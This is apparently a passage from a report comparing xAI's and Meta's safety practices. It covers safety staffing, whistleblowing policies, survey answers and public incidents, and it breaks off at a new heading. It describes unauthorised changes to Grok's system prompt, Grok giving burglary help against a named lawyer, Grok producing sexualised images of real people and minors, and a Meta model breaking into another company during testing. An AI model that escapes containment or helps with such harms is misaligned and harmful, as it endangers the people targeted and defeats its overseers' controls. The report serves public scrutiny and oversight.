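In February 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing anonymous sources, reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI had dozens. A month earlier, CNN had reported that three people with safety-related jobs had recently left xAI: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. All three announced their departures on X without giving a reason. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool, but that doesn't show why the three left. The two outlets may also have counted different jobs as safety work.

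Speaking anonymously to The Verge that February, former employees said that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged". People who leave a company and then talk to reporters are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, and readers cannot tell how close these people were to the safety work. Musk answered on X that safety was everyone's job, not a separate department's. That can work for faults any engineer would notice, but it works less well for testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Such testing takes specialists, and somebody has to be free to report a bad result to the people who want to launch.

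The departures of senior staff are weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute lists two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, as signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and he wrote warmly about xAI when he left. He said a dinner with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, inspired the firm. Wu left in February 2026 without publicly criticising xAI's safety work.

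Published research is a rough check on the staff accounts. The Future of Life Institute counted technical safety publications up to the end of May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI. A company can employ safety staff who don't publish. Z.ai, for example, also had no publications, but it told the institute that more than ten technical staff worked in its safety centre. But xAI has published neither safety research nor a safety headcount, so nothing on the public record contradicts the *Post*'s figure.

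### How xAI prepared Grok's releases

xAI's own admissions are some of the better evidence here, because the company had no reason to invent them. In February and May 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and each time users discovered the result before xAI explained it. Babuschkin wrote on X after the first case that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. One person could therefore alter the instructions of a product used by millions of people, and three months later it happened again. The company responded by publishing its prompts and promising to keep them up to date. That lets outsiders spot a bad change after it goes live, though it doesn't stop one.

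Business Insider reported in July 2025, citing leaked documents, that xAI had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces and conversations to train Grok to recognise emotions. The project was called Skippy. The consent forms gave xAI "perpetual" rights to the material, and some staff worried about how the company might use their likenesses. The sources were anonymous, but the documents make the story easier to trust than an interview alone. The story concerns privacy and provides little evidence about how xAI tested for dangerous capabilities.

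Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI employee, wrote under his own name in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked the unreleased Grok 3 below some OpenAI models at coding. He resigned. Many companies would object to a post about an unreleased product, so his account is only modest evidence about how xAI treats warnings.

### Criticism from rival researchers

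The criticism of xAI that drew the most attention came from safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who posted publicly under their own names. TechCrunch collected their posts in mid-July 2025. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests.

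The critics' employers stood to gain if customers lost confidence in Grok, but the complaint about documentation was easy to check and correct. xAI published no model card until August. Marks also wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before deployment, which is much less certain. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, and the August card included such results. But as an adviser, Hendrycks also had an interest, and the card doesn't show which tests xAI ran before the launch.

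### What xAI told the institute

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) has no reply from Meta, which also skipped the next edition. The table therefore compares Meta's 2026 answers with xAI's from late 2025.

| Subject | xAI, late 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | Exists, not public | Exists, not public; summarised in its code of conduct |
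| Concerns the policy covers | Breaches of law | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns, pressure to compromise on safety, misleading outsiders |
| Outside testing before release | Yes, no tester named | Yes, eight testers named |
| Released the version it tested | Yes | Yes |
| Technical safety teams | No answer | Two named, no headcount |
| State of its safety framework | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
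| Plan to keep general AI controllable | No | Yes, its safety framework |

An xAI employee could report a crime under this policy, but it did not explicitly cover someone who thought a legal release was dangerous or who saw the company break its own safety framework. Staff could report to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or a regulator, but xAI did not list the board. The policy allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical means of protecting the sender's identity. It set no deadlines for a response and did not name specific forms of prohibited retaliation. xAI also said its investigators could look into senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission, which is a strong provision if true.

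xAI also had no written policy of notifying the authorities if a model exceeded its own unacceptable-risk threshold. OpenAI gave the same answer, so this gap is not peculiar to xAI. On the use of models inside the company, xAI's answer appears to have been that it had no formal risk management requirements. Models can do harm there before any customer sees them, for example by sabotaging the code that engineers ask them to write. The framework that xAI published that December promised to consider catastrophic risks before extensive internal use, so the company may have changed its practice soon afterwards.

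xAI's "No" on controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is the bleakest answer in the survey. The form also offered "No, but we're working on it", which Z.ai chose. xAI may have been candid, though, since the Future of Life Institute found that no company had a credible plan. Meta answered "Yes" and cited its scaling framework, which is mainly a procedure for testing and releasing models. The two answers are therefore not good evidence of a large difference in preparation.

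### What xAI's silence shows

xAI was one of four companies that did not reply in 2026, Axios reported, though the questions were not new to it. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists the same four groups of questions that the 2026 survey used, with one fewer on whistleblowing. So an unfamiliar or much longer form doesn't explain the change. Other innocent explanations are available. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February and was preparing to go public when the survey arrived in April, and companies often limit what they tell outsiders before a listing.

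A company may have a policy even if it doesn't answer survey questions about it. Meta did not answer in 2025, but its 2024 code of conduct already referred to a whistleblowing policy, and its 2026 answers described one that covers much more than xAI's. xAI may likewise have a safety team despite its silence on the subject, although the staff accounts make that less likely.

xAI refused to give new answers, so the Future of Life Institute carried the company's 2025 answers into its 2026 grading sheet on whistleblowing. Those answers may now be unfair to xAI, because California's SB 53 has since required developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on investigations. If xAI has complied, its policy is better than the one reviewers saw. The company could have told them so. Because it didn't, employees and the public have no current account of its policy to hold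 it to.

xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose, in May 2024, but it was still describing itself as one in court as late as May 2025. The change became public that August. The court statements may have been a lawyer's oversight, but they are a reason not to trust xAI's unverified survey answers.

### Meta's reorganisations

Meta's safety staff went through several rounds of change in 2025. The new Superintelligence Labs took over Meta's AI work that summer, and in August the company split the unit into four groups. In October it cut about 600 jobs there, mostly outside the small group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Faster decisions have benefits, but fewer conversations give staff fewer chances to object to a release.

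Meta was also replacing people with software in its older risk reviews, which check product changes for problems such as privacy violations and harm to children. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that software would do up to 90% of these assessments and that Meta was considering automating even the reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues. In October it cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews.

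No published figures show how many safety staff Meta lost or hired overall. By April 2026 Meta had a Director of Alignment and Risk. Its survey answers named two teams, one for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and another for AI security. Meta may have built up its work on extreme risks while reducing its reviews of everyday products. Its July grades rose for its safety framework and fell for current harms, which would fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

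After leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* on the record that the Llama 4 team had "fudged a little bit" on the benchmark results by using different versions of the model for different tests. LeCun did not run that team, and he was at odds with the new leadership's approach. Still, he confirmed a suspicion that outsiders already held, so his account deserves more weight than an anonymous one. He was talking about performance scores, not safety tests.

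### Who tested Muse Spark

Meta named eight outside testers in the survey. Apollo Research looked for deception and loss of control, Irregular tested hacking, Handshake AI tried to get round the safeguards, and SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design worked on biological risks. Scale AI tested whether the model refused harmful requests. The question asked for organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta owns 49% of Scale AI. The other seven may well qualify. Meta's answer is still far more useful than xAI's, because readers couldn't have spotted the problem with Scale AI if Meta hadn't named its testers.

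Meta also appears to have given testers a version of the model without its refusal training, which shows what the model can do when its safeguards fail. It did not report testing a version deliberately retrained for dangerous tasks. Like xAI, Meta described its framework as substantially implemented and did not list the remaining work, although the form included a request for this.

### Reporting a concern at Meta

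The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10 on 29 criteria, giving zero wherever it had no information. Meta scored close to the leading companies.

| Area | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
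| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Meta protects former employees, contractors and suppliers as well as current staff, and it was the only company to score for training people to use its reporting system. It is also writing a protocol for reporting breaches of its scaling framework and dangers from catastrophic risk. Part of the protocol's wording closely follows SB 53, so the law probably prompted some of it. Meta's internal governance function will receive the reports, and so will the two executives who assign risk levels and approve releases, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint that those two had misjudged a model would therefore go to them. The institute gave Meta zero for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

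The non-disparagement agreement is the main reason reviewers distrusted the policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed it when she left and later published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, and an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote the book either. Meta has called the book's claims outdated or false.

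A researcher worried about a Muse model would know what happened to her, although her complaints are not about frontier AI and the case doesn't show that Meta has hidden a test result. Meta also scored zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot block safety reports, while Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI 7. SB 53 protects covered staff who report certain serious dangers to the authorities, so the remaining deterrent is mostly against speaking to the press or publishing. Anthropic, too, scored zero for protecting disclosures to the public.

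Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that it had retaliated after he warned executives about security failings. Meta disputes this and says he left because of poor performance. Meta has employed far more people over two decades than xAI has since its founding in 2023, so it has had many more chances to have a public whistleblower. Such cases therefore don't show that Meta treats dissent worse than xAI does.

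## Grok's and Meta's incidents in public use

Most of Grok's failures happened on X, where anyone could take a screenshot, and xAI has explained several of them in writing. Outsiders therefore know far more about these failures than about the work of xAI's safety staff. Meta's failures became public through a leaked document, a trial and the company's own disclosure. Some of these incidents show only that a chatbot was offensive. Others show how well each company controls product changes, tests before release and responds to failures, which is more useful for judging how it would handle a dangerous model.

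### February 2025: a line protecting Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days it had to patch the chatbot because users had posted screenshots in which Grok answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Shortly afterwards, users reading Grok's system prompt noticed a new line that directed it to ignore all sources mentioning that Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

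Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said Musk had no part in it. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt.

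He had a point, since users would have had more trouble finding the line if the prompt had been secret. But blaming the employee's grasp of company culture overlooks the easier remedy of software that rejects a change until a second person approves it.

Removing the line did not fully restore Grok's earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have been steering Grok in some other way, such as by further training, which a published prompt would not show. When somebody asked for more openness about those methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

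### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about organised killings of white South Africans, in answers to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder, one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users complained that the replies were off topic, Grok produced an apology and then wrote about South Africa again. The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer. X appears to have deleted many of the replies.

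xAI gave its explanation two days later. Somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and this person had got round it. The company did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Musk has promoted the same claims about South Africa himself, so suspicion fell on him, but no public evidence connects him to the change.

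xAI promised three things, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

A day after the South African replies, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, attributing it to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly made Grok sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. But the only copy of that prompt came from Grok's own replies, and chatbots often invent such text. By 21 May, Grok was again using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both topics.

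The May failure is worse than the February one because xAI had already had a warning. Having a review process on paper was not enough, since somebody with access could skip it.

### July 2025: what Grok posted

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for some weeks before the chatbot's most notorious failure. The timeline below, in Pacific time, combines xAI's account, the record of prompt changes on GitHub, and press reports.

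| Date, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Musk calls a Grok answer about right-wing violence a "major fail" |
| 4 July | Musk says xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI rewrites Grok's public prompt and permits "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update adds old instructions to Grok on X |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the outputs and starts to investigate |
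| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok on X |
| 8 July, night | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 9 July | Linda Yaccarino resigns as X's chief executive; xAI presents Grok 4 late that night |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories, Jewish Insider reported. Users also asked Grok how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer with a large following on X, and how to rape him. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, reported that Grok listed tools for the burglary and used the times of Stancil's posts over the previous month to estimate when he would be asleep. Stancil said he had found hundreds of such posts.

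In the Stancil replies, Grok gave practical help with a violent crime against a named person, though readers often treat the episode as offensive speech. Refusal training is supposed to prevent that kind of help, whatever a chatbot's tone.

### How the instructions produced the outputs

A user calls Grok on X by typing @grok in a post. xAI's software sends the post, the surrounding thread and the company's instructions to a language model, then posts the model's reply. According to xAI, the update on 7 July changed code upstream of the bot and made the bot add a block of "deprecated" instructions, which the company had stopped using.

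xAI then ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove or change parts of a system to see which ones cause a behaviour. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) both quote. The first line told Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

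None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a company might write any of them to make a chatbot less dull. They caused trouble in threads full of extremist posts, because matching the tone of an antisemitic thread meant sounding antisemitic. A plain refusal would have been less engaging, and the ban on repetition probably pushed Grok to add something new instead of echoing the last post. xAI said the instructions also made Grok reinforce any leanings users had brought out earlier in a thread, so its replies could get worse as the thread went on. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

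The risk of designing a chatbot to adapt to the tone of posts on X was foreseeable. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on the same social network in 2016. Users got Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down.

### How good xAI's explanation is

In an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". She emphasised that xAI had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. The fault was in the layer that connected the model to X, and other services using Grok were unaffected.

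The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the outputs followed the update within hours, and the explanation is specific enough for other engineers to find it plausible. But it is less reassuring about the model than Lim made it sound. If this was the same model that xAI had tested and approved, then a few lines about tone were enough to make it praise Hitler and plan a burglary. Companies train models to refuse such requests partly so that a mistake in the surrounding software does not directly cause harm. Members of the House raised a similar point in July when they asked why observers shouldn't blame the training data and model weights.

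xAI's account also leaves out the new prompt of 6 July, in which it had told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. PolitiFact notes that the same update told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI deleted the first of these lines on the night of 8 July, which suggests that somebody there suspected it. Yet The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched a day later. The company may have concluded from its experiments that the line was harmless, or one team may not have known what another had just removed.

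Prompt changes of this kind do affect Grok's answers. The *New York Times* asked Grok the same political questions under successive versions of its prompt, and The Decoder summarised the results. After the 6 July change, Grok reversed its answer on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on topics such as abortion. So xAI was deliberately and quickly adjusting the politics of a live product to address its owner's complaints, in the same week that an accidental change produced the Hitler posts. The deliberate changes do not explain those posts.

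The word "deprecated" is also a little vague. Saeedy quotes a line that xAI published on 16 May, which told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch page that reposts the company's statement, gives in full the instructions that xAI blamed in July, and they include almost the same wording. Those instructions were probably an earlier version of the prompt, parts of which had been in public use only weeks before. The three lines that xAI singled out may or may not have been in use earlier. If they were, the company had been running the same risk for longer than 16 hours.

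### Testing and monitoring in July

xAI's statement describes its normal tests. The company first evaluates a new language model by itself. It then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole system, including the prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. Lim told Congress that xAI carries out extensive evaluations before any update to Grok.

Either xAI tested the 7 July update in this way and missed behaviour that ordinary users brought out within a day, or its procedure did not cover changes to nearby code. The second explanation seems more likely, since xAI afterwards added new "pre-release processes", and a team that thinks it is changing only supporting code rarely reruns tests of behaviour. A bipartisan letter published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2025) had asked which tests xAI completes before it deploys updates.

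The update was live for 16 hours and 13 minutes, even though xAI had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team less than two months earlier. xAI noticed the outputs in the morning but did not switch Grok off until 3:13 in the afternoon, at least three hours later. To its credit, it shut the whole feature down, which it had not done in earlier incidents, and its explanation was more detailed than most companies give after a failure.

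The May promises still had some effect. Because xAI had put its prompts on GitHub, reporters could date the 6 July change and see the company remove it two days later. The promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review does not seem to have failed either, since nobody has suggested that the July update was a rogue act. xAI had guarded against the cause of the previous incident, but the July incident had a different cause.

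### How governments reacted

On 9 July, an Ankara court blocked access to some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order covered about 50 posts. Turkey often blocks news sites and social media, so the order reflects Turkish speech law more than how dangerous Grok was.

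Poland objected after Grok insulted its politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would report xAI to the European Commission and ask for a possible fine on X, according to Malay Mail (2025). The Commission can act because X is big enough to fall under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. According to *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025), the Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July. It did not open a formal case about Grok until January 2026, after a different scandal.

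The episode did little harm to xAI's standing with the US government. On 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts, the company announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts at the same time. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that September, as recorded in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025). In February 2026 six Democratic senators asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, what safeguards would apply to Grok on military networks.

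### Whether the July repairs held

Within a week, xAI had to patch Grok 4 too. The company explained that when users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and answered with that name. It also said that when asked for its opinion, the model sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said, to match the company's views. Willison (2025) identified the fix as a new line in the prompt requiring Grok to answer independently of the stated beliefs of past versions and of its makers.

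These faults were smaller, and xAI disclosed and fixed them promptly. But they were present when Grok 4 went on sale, and anyone could have found one by asking the model its surname.

Grok's antisemitic posts recurred on a smaller scale in November 2025, when it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted a correction, and the Paris prosecutor's office added the posts to an existing investigation of X. The tests xAI added after July apparently did not cover such claims, or did not cover them in French.

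### The sexualised images of 2025 and 2026

In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs by asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok often complied and posted the images publicly. The people targeted were mostly women, including celebrities and private individuals, and some were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's images showed children in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

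xAI never described this as a bug. It had sold an adult "spicy" mode for its image and video tool since the summer, and in December X gave users an easy way to edit other people's pictures. At the start of January X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. Punishing users is reasonable, but it treats the images as misuse of a neutral tool. A photo editor does not know what a user wants, whereas Grok received each request in plain words and could have refused.

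### Counting the images

The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often clashed with Musk. It estimated that Grok's account on X posted about 4.6 million images between 29 December and 8 January, and it classified a random sample of 20,000 with help from an AI tool. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, which scales up to roughly three million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to a little over 23,000 for the whole period, or one every 41 seconds.

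Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the estimate, not its minimum. The sample contained only 101 such cases, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes as sexualised and judged age from appearance, so a court might not find all of those images illegal. It did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

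Other counts were lower but similar in scale. The *New York Times* found more than 4.4 million images over nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined 20,000 images from the week around Christmas and judged that about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The American group's rate was 0.5%, but it counted only sexualised images of young people, while AI Forensics counted all images of them.

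Musk said in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This may not contradict the campaign group's estimates, which mostly counted something broader than nudity. But defining the problem as nudity leaves out most of what the victims were complaining about.

### Restrictions in stages

xAI tightened Grok in steps. On 7 January, about two weeks after the trend began, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that it was still making sexualised images of prominent women and of minors. Two days later X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered them free. Payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't protect anybody in a photograph. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing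 clothing such as bikinis, for paying users as well, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

Reuters then tested the new rules. Nine of its reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. Rival chatbots, including Meta's, refused the same requests.

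International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-made images were still on xAI's platform. In October Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced that xAI had agreed to further limits for people with British internet addresses. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* says these users can no longer view, make or share pornographic images with the standalone Grok service. xAI also stopped its companion chatbots, such as the anime character Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

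These limits depend on where the user is. That makes sense for legal pornography, because countries differ on it, but it would be a strange way to decide whether Grok may undress a stranger in an image. xAI's rule against revealing images of real people has been broader from the start, though Reuters's tests suggest the company found it hard to enforce.

### What regulators and courts have done

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and the Philippines followed. All three lifted their blocks within weeks, after xAI gave assurances. California's attorney general opened an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop producing such images.

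Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, also opened its case that month. By October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content and complaints, but it had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom could not investigate images that people made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. During the inquiry, Ofcom also found a fault that let accounts without an age check see some pornography on X, which X fixed.

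The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. According to The Paypers, the investigation will examine whether X assessed Grok's risks before building it into the platform. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Act mentioned Grok. X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Drawing on corporate law, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system and that X should have covered it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. The Commission had not ruled by 3 December 2026.

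In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. In the United States, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of herself, including one based on a photograph from her childhood. Other plaintiffs have accused the company of leaving out industry-standard guardrails and of training Grok on abuse material. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. In France, police searched X's offices in February, and *Le Monde* reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

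The scandal also led to an EU ban on AI tools that make sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect at the start of December 2026, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports. Vergnolle doubts that another rule was the best response when the Commission had not yet enforced the existing one, and on this evidence she is probably right.

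### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and compliments on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

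Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. Within weeks it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission asked Meta, xAI and several other companies how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

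Meta's failure was almost the reverse of xAI's in May, when someone bypassed a review. Several departments at Meta had signed off on its rules, including content that the company disowned as soon as a reporter saw it. Adding more reviewers would not obviously have helped, because the existing reviewers had made the mistake.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for breaking the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The state's case began with investigators who posed as children online, and it was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict is fair evidence of how the company has weighed children's safety against growth, but little evidence of how it tests AI models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rightly counted it in the domain on current harms.

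On 6 October 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a new feature, before launching it. The European Commission is asking X a similar question about Grok.

### The break-in during testing

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had broken into another company during testing. OpenAI had reported a similar attack by its own agents a month earlier, so such failures are not limited to low-rated companies.

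This incident is the closest of those here to the risks that safety frameworks exist to address. A successful attack on a real company is better evidence of hacking ability than the simulated break-ins in Meta's framework, even if the target had weak defences. The attack also means that the test environment failed to contain the model. A company has to solve containment before it can safely measure dangerous abilities, because a more capable model can do more damage when containment fails.

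Meta deserves some credit for disclosing the incident. The next month, Zuckerberg mentioned a delay to a Muse model. Meta may have delayed it because of what it learned from the incident, or for other reasons.

### Which failures are about speech

Some of the incidents are more a matter of taste than others. A rater who dislikes rude chatbots could mark xAI down for Grok's jokes, but few of the serious failures were just rudeness.

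| Incident | Harmful output | Where control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Biased answers about Musk and Trump | One employee changed the prompt alone |
| Grok, May 2025 | Conspiracy theory in unrelated replies | Somebody got round the review of prompt changes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler; help with violent crime | Tests missed a code update; slow shutdown |
| Grok, 2025–26 | Sexualised images of real people and minors | No risk assessment in X's reports; weak repairs |
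| Meta, August 2025 | Rules accepting romantic talk with children | Reviewers approved the rules |
| Meta, August 2026 | Attack on a real company | Test environment did not contain the model |

The February incident is the clearest case of bad change control, and it produced almost no offensive speech. The image scandal harmed identifiable people who had said nothing to Grok, so it was not about speech in the usual sense either. Only the Hitler posts and the Holocaust denial are mainly offensive speech, and even they are more useful as evidence about process. A company could deliberately sell a chatbot that tells tasteless jokes and still require two people to approve every change to it.

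xAI's response was quickest when the cause was a single line of text, which it could delete. It was slowest when the problem came from a feature that the company wanted to keep. Stopping Grok from altering pictures of real people altogether would have ended much of the abuse in January, and xAI chose narrower limits that its own model then often ignored. If the staff accounts of a tiny safety team are right, they would help explain both the missing assessment and the slow repair.

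### Evidence about catastrophic risk

The July incident bears on catastrophic risk because the fault was in the instructions for Grok on X, which sit outside the model, as do xAI's filters against biological and chemical misuse. An update that accidentally disabled a filter would be the same kind of mistake as the one on 7 July. It would also be harder to notice, because someone who received help with a toxin would have no reason to make it public, whereas thousands of people saw Grok praise Hitler.

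xAI's own history gives a rough idea of the difference. The company stopped the public failure in July after 16 hours, but it took about three months to notice the language error in its private refusal tests for Grok 4.

Still, incidents are a poor basis for ranking companies. Grok answers in public on a social network, while most people talk to rival chatbots privately, so the same number of bad answers would produce more scandals for xAI. Meta's chatbots may have had many conversations as bad as the ones its rules allowed, and few outsiders would know. A company with no public incidents may have good controls, few users, or incidents that stayed private.

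These cases also don't show whether either company would recognise a dangerous model or hold it back. The staff who test for weapons-related abilities may be different from those who edit a chatbot's personality, and may follow stricter rules. Grok's failures don't show whether the model knows enough to help build a weapon. Meta's break-in shows a dangerous ability, but a single case can't establish how often the company's test environments fail.

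xAI did improve after each failure, but it mostly learned by letting the public find the fault first. That is tolerable for a bad joke and much less so for the images, whose victims could not get them back. For a pathogen, one failure might be enough to cause the disaster that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

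## Independent tests of Grok and Meta models

Outsiders have run many tests that give Grok and its rivals the same requests, which allows a fairer comparison than counting public incidents. They have run far fewer on Meta's models, and the main 2026 comparisons have no result for Muse.

### The benchmarks in the institute's index

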